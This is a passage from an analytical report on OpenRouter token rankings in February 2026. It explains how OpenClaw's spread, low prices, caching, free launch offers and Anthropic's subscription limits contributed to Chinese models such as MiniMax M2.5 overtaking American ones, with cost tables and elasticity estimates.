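The shares depend on the period the token counts cover, which the page did not give. The model ranking higher on the page was weekly, but the app ranking must cover a single day, because a month later, on 23 March, OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* listed OpenClaw at 671 billion tokens in the same kind of ranking and at 4.97 trillion for the week, an average of 710 billion a day. The weekly and daily figures for Claude Code and Cline also fit a daily ranking.

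The February ranking was almost certainly daily too. Gülen gives OpenRouter's total as about 12.1 trillion tokens a week, or 1.73 trillion a day. OpenClaw's 291 billion would be 17% of the platform's tokens if daily, but only 2.4% if weekly. That month, *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from Andreessen Horowitz, which co-wrote the OpenRouter study, separately put OpenClaw's share at about 13%, much closer to the daily reading.

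The shares in the table are rough, because they compare one day's app use with the average for a week. 22 February was a Sunday, so the app figures probably cover a weekend day. Programmers may use their tools less on weekends, while a personal agent may keep running.

The ranking also covers less than half of the traffic. Its 20 apps used about 755 billion tokens, or 44% of an average day's total. According to OpenRouter's *App attribution*, an app can appear only if its requests include its web address, and developers can hide a new app from the public list. A company's internal agent might therefore use billions of tokens a day without appearing. liteLLM is in the ranking, but it is a library that programmers build into their own software, so its 33.5 billion tokens could come from almost any kind of software.

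Within those limits, the ranking suggests that agents were the main source of tokens. OpenClaw and the seven clearest examples of programming or general agents used 592 billion tokens, 78% of the total for the 20 apps. Six apps for role-play and character chat used about 76 billion, or 10%. Claude Code's low position is weak evidence about its popularity, because most of its users connect directly to Anthropic.

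### How OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw was less than three months old when Chinese models overtook American ones. Its first code dates from 25 November 2025, as Willison (2026) noted on 15 February, the last day of the crossover week. By then, 600 people had contributed to it and 196,000 had starred (bookmarked) it on GitHub. Its name had changed twice, from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw.

Almost all of its growth on OpenRouter came in February. GPTProto Official, a company blog describing a chart from Andreessen Horowitz, gives these shares of OpenRouter's tokens:

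| Week beginning | OpenClaw's share (%) |
|---|---|
| 22 December | 0 |
| 5 January | Less than 0.5 |
| 12 January | About 1.5 |
| 19 and 26 January | About 0.8 |
| Mid-February | 13 |

The blog confuses OpenClaw with Claude Code in places, but its final figure matches a16z's, and a16z also describes a surge over two weeks. Interest on GitHub rose at about the same time. Accio's *OpenClaw platform drives AI model usage to record highs*, another company blog, reports that OpenClaw gained about 66,000 stars between 29 January and 2 February. People were also buying computers to run it. According to a16z, the Amazon price of a Mac mini, a small desktop computer that many users left running for their agent, rose by about 15% within a few weeks.

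The surge therefore started before MiniMax released M2.5 and Zhipu released GLM-5, and well before the holiday. OpenClaw doesn't include a model of its own, so every new user had to choose one. That made early February a good time to release a cheap model that could use tools. M2.5 and GLM-5 could gain new OpenClaw users without anyone having to abandon an existing set-up.

OpenClaw's developers also made Chinese models easier to choose. On 24 January, its configuration still named Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the primary model, according to Accio. On 31 January, the developers announced a version that let people use Kimi K2.5 and Moonshot's programming service for free and connect to MiniMax with a single login, NDTV (2026) reported. The MiniMax model available then predated M2.5.

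These offers probably added few tokens to OpenRouter directly. Someone who logs in with a MiniMax account sends requests straight to MiniMax, and the same is presumably true of Moonshot's programming service. The offers could still have increased OpenRouter use indirectly by showing people that an agent could run well on a Chinese model. By February, OpenClaw users on OpenRouter were mostly choosing open-weight models, according to a16z.

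In WorkOS's *Why MiniMax M2.5 is the most popular model on OpenRouter right now* (2026), one user wrote about why they chose M2.5. They ran OpenClaw all day on a small desktop computer and used M2.5 to answer every conversational request. An agent like this can use tokens around the clock.

After the crossover, OpenClaw's daily use on OpenRouter kept growing, from 291 billion tokens on 22 February to 671 billion on 23 March. Its weekly total on 23 March was 71% higher than the week before.

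### Did limits on Claude subscriptions move users to paid APIs?

Anthropic sells Claude by subscription, for a flat monthly fee, and through its API, which charges per token. A subscription can be much cheaper for someone who runs agents all day. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* quotes a programmer who wrote that a month of Claude Code could easily use over $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices. The most expensive individual subscription cost $200 a month.

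Some outside tools let people use their Claude subscriptions by sending requests that appeared to come from Claude Code. Anthropic blocked these requests in January 2026. According to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026), users of OpenCode and Clawdbot (later renamed OpenClaw) found on 9 January that their tools had stopped working. Anthropic said the tools caused bugs it couldn't diagnose, but many programmers suspected the real reason was cost.

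The block came five weeks before the crossover, so it might seem to explain why people moved to OpenRouter and then to cheaper models. Some subscribers did cancel and move their work elsewhere, PiunikaWeb reports. But they had several alternatives, and most of them would not have added to the Chinese total:

- Claude Code still worked with a subscription.
- OpenCode quickly added support for ChatGPT subscriptions, with OpenAI's help.
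- OpenCode also launched its own $200 monthly plan.
- Customers could pay Anthropic for each token, either directly or through OpenRouter, where their use would count as American.

The block would have raised the Chinese total only if people moved to OpenRouter and chose a Chinese model there. Neither VentureBeat nor PiunikaWeb reports how many people did.

The timing also counts against the block having had a large effect. OpenClaw's share of OpenRouter's tokens was about 1.5% in the week after the block, then fell to 0.8%, and rose sharply only when the project became famous. OpenCode, the best-known target of the block, was not among the top 20 apps on 22 February, although it may not have identified itself to OpenRouter.

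Some OpenClaw users also seem to have kept using their Claude subscriptions after January, since Anthropic stopped them again in April. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that OpenClaw users would have to pay through the API or buy extra usage. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." In May Anthropic partly reversed the decision by giving subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside agents.

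The April limits may have sent more people to OpenRouter, but they came seven weeks too late to cause the crossover. The January block may have contributed slightly by discouraging programmers from relying on a flat-rate subscription.

### Where were the users?

Accounts billed in the United States sent 47.17% of OpenRouter's tokens in the 2025 study, and accounts billed in China sent 6.01%. The Asia Business Daily reported these figures as shares of users, but Aubakirova and colleagues give them as shares of tokens in the online version of the study.

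Singapore was second with 9.21%, and Germany third with 7.51%. Some of the Singapore accounts may belong to Chinese companies that pay through an office there, but even if all of them did, the combined share for China and Singapore would be only about 15%. Language is another rough check. Simplified Chinese made up 4.95% of tokens and English 82.87%, but programmers in China may write many of their prompts in English or code.

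The shares are also not precise to two decimal places. The study gives North America 47.22% of tokens, which is less than its figures for the United States and Canada combined. The shares describe 2025, before OpenClaw became popular.

The four Chinese models in the 22 February ranking processed 5.62 trillion of roughly 12.1 trillion tokens. If the shares by country were still about the same in February, accounts in China would have sent about 0.73 trillion tokens in total, so they accounted for at most 13% of the four models' use. Accounts outside the United States would have sent about 6.4 trillion. If no American had used the four models, the models would have received 88% of all the tokens sent from everywhere else. That is hard to believe, so Americans must have used them heavily.

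Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer and a co-author of the study, gave a similar account. According to Gülen, he said Chinese open-weight models had gained a significant share because they were "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms." OpenRouter records the account, app and model for its requests, so Clark was in a position to know, but he gave no figures, so the size of the difference is unclear.

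### Which app used which model?

OpenRouter has records that show which software sent the tokens. Its guide to app attribution describes a list of the top apps on each model's page and a chart of the models each app uses. The ranking page for 22 February has neither, so it doesn't show what share of OpenClaw's tokens went to M2.5.

At its rate on 22 February, OpenClaw would send about 2.04 trillion tokens in a week. The four Chinese models in that day's ranking led the six American ones by 2.08 trillion. If all of OpenClaw's tokens went to the Chinese models, the two groups would have been almost level without it. If its tokens were split equally between the two groups, removing them would not have changed the lead.

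a16z's statement that OpenClaw mostly used open-weight models makes a large contribution to the Chinese lead more likely. But "mostly" could mean 55% or 95%, and some open-weight models are American, including OpenAI's gpt-oss series. A more detailed breakdown is available for late 2026, when OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* listed the app's ten most used models for the month. Eight of them were Chinese, and those eight processed 94% of the tokens in the list. OpenClaw's users clearly came to prefer Chinese models, though the models they were using by then did not exist in February.

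OpenClaw and the three largest programming agents, Kilo Code, BLACKBOXAI and Cline, can't account for all the use of the four Chinese models. At their rates on 22 February, the four apps would send about 3.8 trillion tokens in a week. Even if all of those tokens went to the Chinese models, other software sent at least 1.8 trillion, or about a third of the models' total. The apps probably sent the Chinese models less than 3.8 trillion, because they also offered American models. Of the programming agents, Kilo Code is the most likely to have sent a large share of its tokens to M2.5, since it offered the model free for a week from 12 February.

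DeepSeek V3.2 may also have had different users from the other three. In the 2025 study, role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the tokens that DeepSeek's models processed, and programming made up only a small fraction. If that was still true in February, many of V3.2's 742 billion tokens came from people talking to fictional characters in apps such as Janitor AI.

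## How much did low prices and free access matter?

Low prices made it practical to run an agent on a Chinese model all day. M2.5 cost about one-seventeenth as much as Claude Opus 4.6 for the same work. But price alone doesn't explain the crossover, because open-weight models had been much cheaper than closed ones throughout 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash was about as cheap as Kimi K2.5. Free offers helped M2.5 and GLM-5 reach programmers in their first days. The end of those offers may explain about half of the 40% fall in M2.5's use in late February, but M2.5 stayed in first place after they ended.

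### Prices in February 2026

These are the prices in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Developer's price: input | Developer's price: output | OpenRouter: input | OpenRouter: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 (as announced) | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| MiniMax M2.5-Lightning | 0.30 | 2.40 | – | – |
| GLM-5 | 1.00 | 3.20 | 0.30 | 2.55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.60 | 3.00 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.42 | – | – |
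| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.50 | 3.00 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.00 | 15.00 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The OpenRouter prices come from Gülen's article of 25 February, and the others are the developers' list prices. An open-weight model can be cheaper on OpenRouter than from its developer because other hosts sell it too. That probably explains GLM-5's low input price.

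The price of M2.5 is less clear. MiniMax announced two versions that differ only in speed and price. M2.5-Lightning generates 100 tokens per second. The standard version generates 50, and MiniMax said it costs half as much, which would mean $0.15 for input and $1.20 for output. But Kilo gave the input price as $0.30 when it launched the model, and Gülen reported the same figure. Most likely, MiniMax halved only the output price, and another host on OpenRouter undercut it by ten cents.

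MiniMax M2.5's price kept changing after February. LLM Reference's *MiniMax M2.5 on OpenRouter* (2026) lists $0.15 and $1.15 in May, and OpenRouter later listed $0.27 and $0.95. The calculations below use the February OpenRouter price of $0.30 and $1.10.

Some later reports compare M2.5's price with a Claude Opus price of $75 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged that for Opus 4.1, but cut the price to $25 with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and kept it there for Opus 4.6. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) still lists $5 for input and $25 for output in April. The old price makes Opus look 68 times as expensive as M2.5 for output, but it was about 23 times as expensive.

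### What did an agent cost to run?

MiniMax advertised that running M2.5 continuously for an hour at 100 tokens per second cost $1. An hour at that speed produces 360,000 output tokens, which cost $0.86 at $2.40 per million. The remaining $0.14 would buy about 450,000 input tokens, or 1.3 for each output token.

Agents use far more input than output. For one day, OpenRouter's page for MiniMax M2.5 showed 133 billion prompt tokens and about 1.05 billion tokens of reasoning and answers, a ratio of 126 to one. At February prices and without caching, input would make up 97% of the bill, so comparisons based on output prices, including the mistaken one with Opus, cover only the remaining 3%.

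MiniMax's programming test gives a more realistic hourly cost. M2.5 processed 3.52 million tokens in 22.8 minutes, a rate of about 9.3 million an hour. If nearly all of them were input at the full price, they would cost about $2.80. At the average price with caching, which Kilo put at $0.06 per million tokens, they would cost $0.56, plus at most $0.86 for output. So $1 an hour is a fair estimate for an agent with good caching, but only about a third of what an agent without caching would cost.

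Caching only helps when a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, as an agent's requests usually do. The requests also have to reach the same host, since one company can't normally use another's cache.

The cost of a task is:

cost = new input × *p*ᵢₙ + repeated input × *p*꜀ₐ꜀ₕₑ + output × *p*ₒᵤₜ

Each *p* is a price per token. Take the agent from the previous section, which starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step. After 55 steps it has sent 3.52 million input tokens, but only 118,000 of them were new. The other 3.4 million, or 97%, were repeats. Suppose the model writes 500 tokens per step and cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price, a common discount:

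| Model | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $1.00 | $0.14 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $1.09 | $0.17 |
| GLM-5, OpenRouter price | $1.13 | $0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | $1.84 | $0.31 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $2.19 | $0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $10.97 | $1.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $18.29 | $2.98 |

With caching, a programmer whose agent did 100 such tasks a week would pay $17 for M2.5 and $298 for Opus. Caching affects the price almost as much as the choice of model does. Opus with caching costs less than three times as much as M2.5 without it.

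The table assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens for a task, so it understates the relative cost of wordier models. MiniMax reported that M2.5's cost per task on SWE-bench Verified was 10% of Opus's, but based on these prices alone it would be about 6%. One possible reason is that Opus used fewer tokens per task.

The price gap between American and Chinese models was also smaller than the comparison with Claude suggests. Gemini 3 Flash cost slightly less than Kimi K2.5. Without caching, the task would cost $3.61 with GLM-5 at Zhipu's own price, nearly twice as much as with Gemini. A developer who just wanted a cheap model could have picked an American one. DeepSeek V3.2 was the cheapest of the seven, yet M2.5 processed almost four times as many tokens in the 22 February ranking.

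### Why were the prices so low?

The most obvious reason for M2.5's low price is its small number of active parameters, which reduces the computation for every token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of model prices, points to the same cause more generally. It estimates that American models cost 63 times as much to train as Chinese ones, and attributes the gap to mixture-of-experts designs. It finds no statistically significant difference between the two countries in the price of computation. It also finds that a 1% lower training cost goes with a 0.43% lower price for using the model. On that estimate, a 63-fold difference in training cost would go with about a sixfold difference in price.

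Active parameter counts can't fully explain the prices. DeepSeek V3.2 uses almost four times as many active parameters as M2.5 and still had the lower price. Sparse attention reduces the cost of long prompts for DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, and caching does the same for repeated text in all of these models.

Competition among hosts also keeps prices down. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of prices and use on OpenRouter, found that the number of hosts grew from 27 in late 2024 to 90 a year later. Fourteen open-weight models each had at least ten hosts. Most closed models had only one, and when there were several, they nearly always charged the same price.

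Hosts of open-weight models also changed prices more often, in 10.5% of weeks compared with 0.9% for closed models, weighted by use. Demirer and colleagues estimate that an open-weight model cost 87% less than a closed one with similar features and the same score on a combined index of tests.

OpenRouter gave hosts an extra reason to cut prices. It chose among them at random, weighting each by the inverse square of its price, so a host that halved its price quadrupled its weight.

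A lower price often meant slower service. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compares hosts of ten open-weight models on several tasks and finds that more expensive hosts tended to respond faster in all 21 comparisons. The median correlation between price and response time was −0.61. Users who run agents overnight may accept slower responses in exchange for a smaller bill.

Some companies may also have sold tokens too cheaply to make a profit. AlgeriaTech describes a 2025 price war in which ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba cut prices to keep their market share. A young company has reason to forgo profit at first, since developers who build software around its model may stay when the price rises.

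However, the Chinese developers probably weren't losing money on each token. Outside hosts, which have less to gain from making a particular model popular, sold the same open-weight models for similar or lower prices. These hosts don't pay for training either, so their prices roughly indicate what the models cost to run. MiniMax and Zhipu could therefore have covered their running costs at these prices without recovering what they spent on training.

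### How much does use respond to price?

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% rise in price. An elasticity of −1 means that use falls by about 1%, so total spending stays roughly the same. Studies of OpenRouter give very different elasticities, mainly because they compare different things.

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's use against its price and found almost no relationship. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06. This comparison doesn't separate price from quality, and good models tend to be both expensive and popular, which can hide the effect of price.

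Demirer and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing hosts of the same open-weight model. Their data consist of 32,539 daily observations, each for one host and one model. They estimated the elasticity in three ways:

- Adjusting for the date and for features such as speed gave −0.55.
- Comparing only hosts of the same model gave −1.08.
- Also removing lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in a model's popularity gave −1.11.

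These estimates apply to a choice between companies selling the same model, so they say little about whether a programmer would leave Claude for M2.5. OpenRouter's automatic choice of host may also have produced much of the effect, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. Under the inverse-square rule, a host with share *s* of first attempts has an elasticity of:

−2 × (1 − *s*)

A host with 10% of the requests would have a price elasticity of −1.8, and one with 45% would have −1.1, even if no customer looked at prices.

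Lisk (2026), *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, is more relevant to February because it compares groups of different models and its data run just past the week of the crossover. The study used weekly data on 53 models from August 2025 to 22 February 2026. Individual models rarely changed price, so Lisk combined them into 20 products, such as one developer's flagship models or its low-cost ones. To separate the effect of price from other causes of popularity, Lisk used the number and quality of competing models to predict prices.

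Lisk estimated an average elasticity of −0.78. When one product's price rose by 10%, use of another product in the same group (open-weight or closed) rose by about 1.3%, while use of a product in the other group rose by only 0.08%. So a cheap new open-weight model would take most of its users from other open-weight models and few from Claude or Gemini.

That result fits the February totals, since use of Chinese models grew by much more than use of American models fell. It also fits the rapid spread of OpenClaw, whose new users were choosing a model for the first time.

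The −0.78 figure is less certain because it depends on an assumption about how much use takes place outside OpenRouter. Other reasonable assumptions gave −1.10 and −1.21. If −0.78 is right, developers could have earned more by raising prices, because a 1% increase would reduce use by less than 1%. Lisk suggests they may have kept prices low to attract users and make it harder for them to leave. They would then have been giving up short-term profit, but not necessarily selling below cost.

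OpenAI's summer discounts come closer to an experiment. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenAI halved the price of two new models, GPT 5.6 Terra and Luna, on OpenRouter. It also cut their list prices on 30 July, which brought the total reduction to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that Terra's daily tokens rose 5.6-fold and Luna's rose 13.8-fold. Use of Sol, which OpenAI released in the same series on the same day but didn't discount, rose by only 11%.

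After adjusting for Sol's growth, these figures imply elasticities of about −1.8 for Terra and −1.1 for Luna. About three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies. Sol's use also jumped when its own half-price offer began on 17 August. A large, well-publicised price cut can move a lot of traffic on OpenRouter, at least for a new model, but it's hard to separate the effect of the price from that of the publicity.

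The range of elasticity estimates is too wide to calculate how much of M2.5's use was due to its price. Its input price was about a seventeenth of Opus's. That difference would increase use by about 18% if the elasticity were −0.06, or multiply it by about 22 if the elasticity were −1.1. Neither calculation accounts for the difference in quality.

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Open-weight models were far cheaper than closed models the whole time, so price alone doesn't explain these changes. A low price was probably necessary for M2.5's success, especially with agents that resend millions of tokens, but something else had to change in February. The new models and the spread of OpenClaw are both possible explanations.

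On 12 February, Zhipu raised the price of new subscriptions to its programming plan by at least 30% because the number of users was growing quickly, according to Li and Cash of Reuters. This suggests that Zhipu had more demand than it could easily serve. GLM-5's weekly tokens on OpenRouter then rose by 158%, but that doesn't show that price hardly mattered, because Zhipu sells the plan directly and the increase didn't apply to OpenRouter customers, who pay per token. The increase could even have sent a few programmers to OpenRouter.

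### Free offers and how OpenRouter counted them

Kilo Code's free week of M2.5 from 12 February was one of several such offers. Gülen reports that Cline ran a similar promotion. Qoder (2026) says users of its programming tool could try M2.5 free from 12 to 15 February, though three features still cost money. Qoder wasn't among OpenRouter's 20 largest apps, and its requests may not have passed through OpenRouter.

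GLM-5 was also free at times. Before its launch, anyone could use it for free as Pony Alpha, and OpenRouter counted that use under the Pony Alpha name. After the launch, Kilo offered it free "through Sunday", probably the first Sunday, 15 February. Lyubimova, writing for the website AIGazine, describes a day when Kilo processed about 313 billion tokens on OpenRouter, about 222 billion of them with GLM-5.

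The free access to Kimi K2.5 for OpenClaw users probably bypassed OpenRouter, so it would not have affected the ranking.

Lyubimova's figures show that OpenRouter counted at least some free use, but not which entry in the model ranking included it. M2.5 appeared under its ordinary name on 22 February. OpenRouter's *Data API* confirms that free versions have their own entries, so M2.5's 2.83 trillion tokens should exclude use of any separate free version.

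A free version of M2.5 did exist at some point. Kilo lists it as "minimax/minimax-m2.5:free", created on 12 February, although that could just be the original model's date. If Kilo's users were on this version in the week before 22 February, they used less than 437 billion tokens, because otherwise it would have been in the top ten. None of those tokens would have counted towards M2.5's first place or the Chinese total for listed models.

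The other possibility is that Kilo or MiniMax paid for ordinary requests, which would be free to users but count under the model's usual name. This seems more likely for a large promotion, because OpenRouter limits how many requests a customer can send to its free versions. Gülen also assumed that the giveaways had increased M2.5's total. But neither Kilo nor OpenRouter published a breakdown that would show which happened.

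Free use could have mattered most in the week of the crossover, since Kilo's users had free access to M2.5 on every day it was available. The growth rates in the 22 February ranking imply that M2.5 processed about 0.95 trillion tokens in the previous seven days and GLM-5 about 0.37 trillion. The Chinese lead in the crossover week was 1.18 trillion tokens. Although the two periods differ by about a day, free offers could account for the whole lead only if they supplied most of both models' tokens. This is plausible for GLM-5, given Kilo's 222 billion tokens in one day, but there is no comparable figure for M2.5, which processed more tokens.

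### The fall in late February

The free week at Kilo had ended by 19 February, and M2.5's use soon dropped. The figures for 28 February come from CGTN, which gave only a minimum for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, 600 billion tokens each. Both ranked below DeepSeek V3.2, so neither can have had more than its 798 billion.

| Model | Week shown on 22 February (trillions) | Week reported on 28 February (trillions) | Change |
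|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.83 | About 1.7 | −40% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.10 | 0.6 to 0.8 | −27% to −45% |
| GLM-5 | 0.950 | 0.6 to 0.8 | −16% to −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.838 | 0.997 | +19% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.742 | 0.798 | +8% |

Monthly figures support the fall in M2.5's use. KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage*, published on 26 February, reports that M2.5 had processed 4.55 trillion tokens so far that month. About 3.78 trillion of those were processed in the two weeks up to 21 February. The remaining 0.77 trillion, spread over three or four days, averages between 0.19 and 0.26 trillion a day, down from 0.40 trillion a day in the week before.

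The end of Kilo's free offer is an obvious possible cause of the fall. If the ranking of 22 February covered the 15th to the 21st, it included four days of the free week, and the later ranking included none. To explain the whole fall of 1.13 trillion tokens, free use would have had to average about 280 billion tokens a day over those four days. That is nearly as much as Kilo's total on the day Lyubimova describes, when most of its tokens went to GLM-5.

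Kilo was processing 142 billion tokens a day in the 22 February ranking. If every token had gone to M2.5 and every user had left when the offer ended, four days at that rate would come to 0.57 trillion tokens, half of the fall. Cline's promotion could have added to this, but Cline was only about a third of Kilo's size. The share of the fall explained would be higher if Kilo was much busier during the free week. If Kilo's users were on the separate free version, the end of the offer would explain none of the fall.

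Fading novelty probably caused some of the decline. Developers often try a new model for a few days, then return to their old one or move on to the next. Kimi K2.5 had been out for nearly a month, and Gülen reports that its use had already fallen by 20% the week before, when M2.5 and GLM-5 were growing fast. If GLM-5's free offer ended on 15 February, its later decline also had little to do with Kilo, because almost all of the 950 billion tokens came after that date. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which both grew, had been available since December and so were already less novel.

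Use of a model doesn't have to collapse when a discount ends. In the six days after OpenAI's discounts on Terra and Luna ended, only about 32% of the customers who had tried the models were still using them, but the two models' average daily tokens were 38% higher than during the offer. A few heavy users can make up for the tokens lost when everyone else leaves. This comparison makes M2.5's prospects look too good, though, because OpenAI had permanently cut its list prices during the promotion, while Kilo's users went from paying nothing to paying the normal price.

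Even after the fall, M2.5 processed about 70% more tokens than Gemini 3 Flash, the next most used model. M2.5 was still cheap, but most of its users no longer got it free through Kilo's launch offer.

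## How much did each release add to the Chinese total?

M2.5 added the most, about 1.44 trillion tokens in the crossover week and 2.6 trillion in the week after. Without it, the Chinese models would not have led in either week. Kimi K2.5 added almost as much in the crossover week, about 1.32 trillion tokens, which was also more than the Chinese lead of 1.18 trillion. GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 widened the lead, but the Chinese models would have led without either of them. The reported fall in the American total probably wasn't real, because *National Business Daily* seems to have counted five American models in one week and four in the next.

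### Tokens by model in each week

OpenRouter's rankings don't cover the same days as the newspaper's weeks, but two rankings published close together are enough to estimate each model's tokens for those weeks. The ranking of 22 February gives each model's tokens for 15 to 21 February and the percentage change from 8 to 14 February. OpenRouter's ranking of 25 February does the same for 18 to 24 February and 11 to 17 February. For M2.5, the calculation is:

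- 8 to 14 February: 2.83 trillion after a 197% rise, so 2.83 / 2.97 = 0.95 trillion
- 11 to 17 February: 2.09 trillion after a 15% fall, so 2.09 / 0.85 = 2.46 trillion
- 15 to 17 February: 2.46 − 0.95 = 1.51 trillion, or 0.50 trillion a day, since M2.5 had no use before the 12th
- 9 to 15 February: 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45 trillion

Reports at the time attributed 1.44 trillion of the 3.21 trillion-token increase in OpenRouter's weekly volume to M2.5, which is almost the same as this section's estimate. The other estimates below assume that each model's volume changed evenly between one seven-day period and the next.

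| Model | 9 to 15 February (trillions) | 16 to 22 February (trillions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.44 | 2.58 | +1.14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.32 | 1.03 | −0.29 |
| GLM-5 | 0.54 | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.74 | 0.75 | +0.01 |
| Total | 4.04 | 5.26 | +1.22 |

The totals are within about 2% of the newspaper's 4.12 and 5.16 trillion, so the newspaper probably counted only these four Chinese models in both weeks.

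The often-repeated 61% Chinese share almost certainly describes 11 to 17 February, which overlaps both of the newspaper's weeks. Gülen reported that share from data published on 24 February, with M2.5 at 2.45 trillion tokens, Kimi K2.5 at 1.21 trillion and GLM-5 at 780 billion. Ullah, writing for AIGazine, gives the same figures except for GLM-5, where his 881 billion better fits the reported Chinese total of 5.3 trillion. The same method gives estimates of 2.46, 1.20 and 0.88 trillion for 11 to 17 February.

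### The totals without each model

Subtracting each model from the newspaper's totals gives these results, in trillions of tokens:

| Model removed | Chinese total, 9 to 15 February | Lead over American total (2.94) | Chinese total, 16 to 22 February | Lead over American total (2.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | +1.18 | 5.16 | +2.46 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.68 | −0.26 | 2.58 | −0.12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.80 | −0.14 | 4.13 | +1.43 |
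| GLM-5 | 3.58 | +0.64 | 4.26 | +1.56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.38 | +0.44 | 4.41 | +1.71 |
| M2.5 and GLM-5 | 2.14 | −0.80 | 1.68 | −1.02 |

In the crossover week, removing either M2.5 or Kimi K2.5 would have put the Chinese total behind. A week later, it would have stayed ahead after the removal of any single model except M2.5. Without M2.5, the gap would have been only 0.12 trillion tokens, and these estimates are too imprecise to show which total would have been larger.

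Kimi K2.5 was used nearly as much as M2.5 in February. KrASIA put Kimi K2.5 at 4.02 trillion tokens for the month to about the 25th, compared with 4.55 trillion for M2.5. Kimi K2.5 gets little credit in accounts of the crossover because its use was already falling when M2.5 took over.

### What would M2.5's users have used instead?

Subtracting M2.5's tokens from the Chinese total assumes that nobody who used M2.5 would have used another model instead. Some of them clearly would have. Without M2.5, the Chinese total for the crossover week is 0.26 trillion tokens below the American total. The two totals would have been level if other listed Chinese models had picked up just 18% of M2.5's tokens and American models none.

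Without M2.5, some of its users would have gone to American models, but probably not many, because Lisk found that open-weight models compete mainly with each other. He estimates that substitution is about 15 times as strong within the open-weight and closed groups as between them (95% range 10 to 49). Closed models handled about three times as many tokens in his data, so for every token that moves between an open-weight model and a closed one, about five move between open-weight models. If M2.5's users had spread out in that way, and if all open-weight models were Chinese and all closed models American, the Chinese and American totals would have been level once 27% of M2.5's tokens had gone to other listed models. Lisk studied prices rather than launches, so this is only a rough guide.

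The most obvious alternative was M2.1, MiniMax's previous model. Its use just before the launch can be estimated from what the other Chinese models leave over:

- The newspaper's Chinese total for 2 to 8 February was 2.27 trillion tokens.
- Kimi K2.5 probably processed 1.1 to 1.25 trillion of them, judging by KrASIA's monthly total and the later weekly figures.
- DeepSeek V3.2 probably processed 0.65 to 0.7 trillion. Aigazine lists it at 626 billion for a slightly earlier week, and it was at about 735 billion by 8 to 14 February.

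That leaves 0.3 to 0.5 trillion tokens. MiniMax's M2.1 is the most likely source, because humanspiral, a forum user who followed the rankings, noted that MiniMax's model and Kimi K2.5 were the only top models whose use grew in the week of 2 February. Some could have come from another model, such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which ranked second in an OpenRouter ranking earlier in the year with 416 billion tokens.

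If M2.1 had kept 0.5 trillion tokens a week, it would have made the newspaper's list, where the lowest American model had about 0.44 trillion. The Chinese total without M2.5 would then have been 3.18 trillion, still ahead of the American total. At 0.4 trillion, M2.1 would have missed the list, and the Chinese total would have been 2.68 trillion. A difference of 0.1 trillion tokens in M2.1's use could therefore decide whether the Chinese total would have passed the American total without M2.5.

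By May, M2.1's use on OpenRouter had fallen to 4.36 billion tokens a week, about 1% of its likely level in early February. But even if all its users had moved to M2.5 on the first day, they would have accounted for at most 0.5 trillion of M2.5's 2.58 trillion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 February, or about a fifth. MiniMax's company-wide figures also suggest that the growth was not just users switching versions. In a statement reproduced by GMT8 Press, the company said average daily use of the whole M2 series was more than six times as high in February as in December.

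When DeepSeek later updated a model, people changing version could explain about a fifth of the new version's growth. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化* reports that use of a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew by 43% in the week to 1 November, but use of the old and new versions together grew by only 22%. The new version gained about 14.5 trillion tokens and the old one lost 3.1 trillion, which is 21% of that gain. Developers got the update without changing any code, whereas M2.1 and M2.5 had separate names on OpenRouter.

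Some of GLM-5's first tokens also came from a mere change of name, as users of Pony Alpha switched to it.

M2.5 and GLM-5 processed about 3.5 trillion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 February, and most of that can't be traced to losses by other models in the rankings. Kimi K2.5 was about 0.35 trillion below its peak, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 0.18 trillion below its early February level, and M2.1 had lost at most 0.5 trillion. Together, these losses come to at most about 1 trillion tokens. The rest was new use, use taken from smaller models, or growth that other models would otherwise have had.

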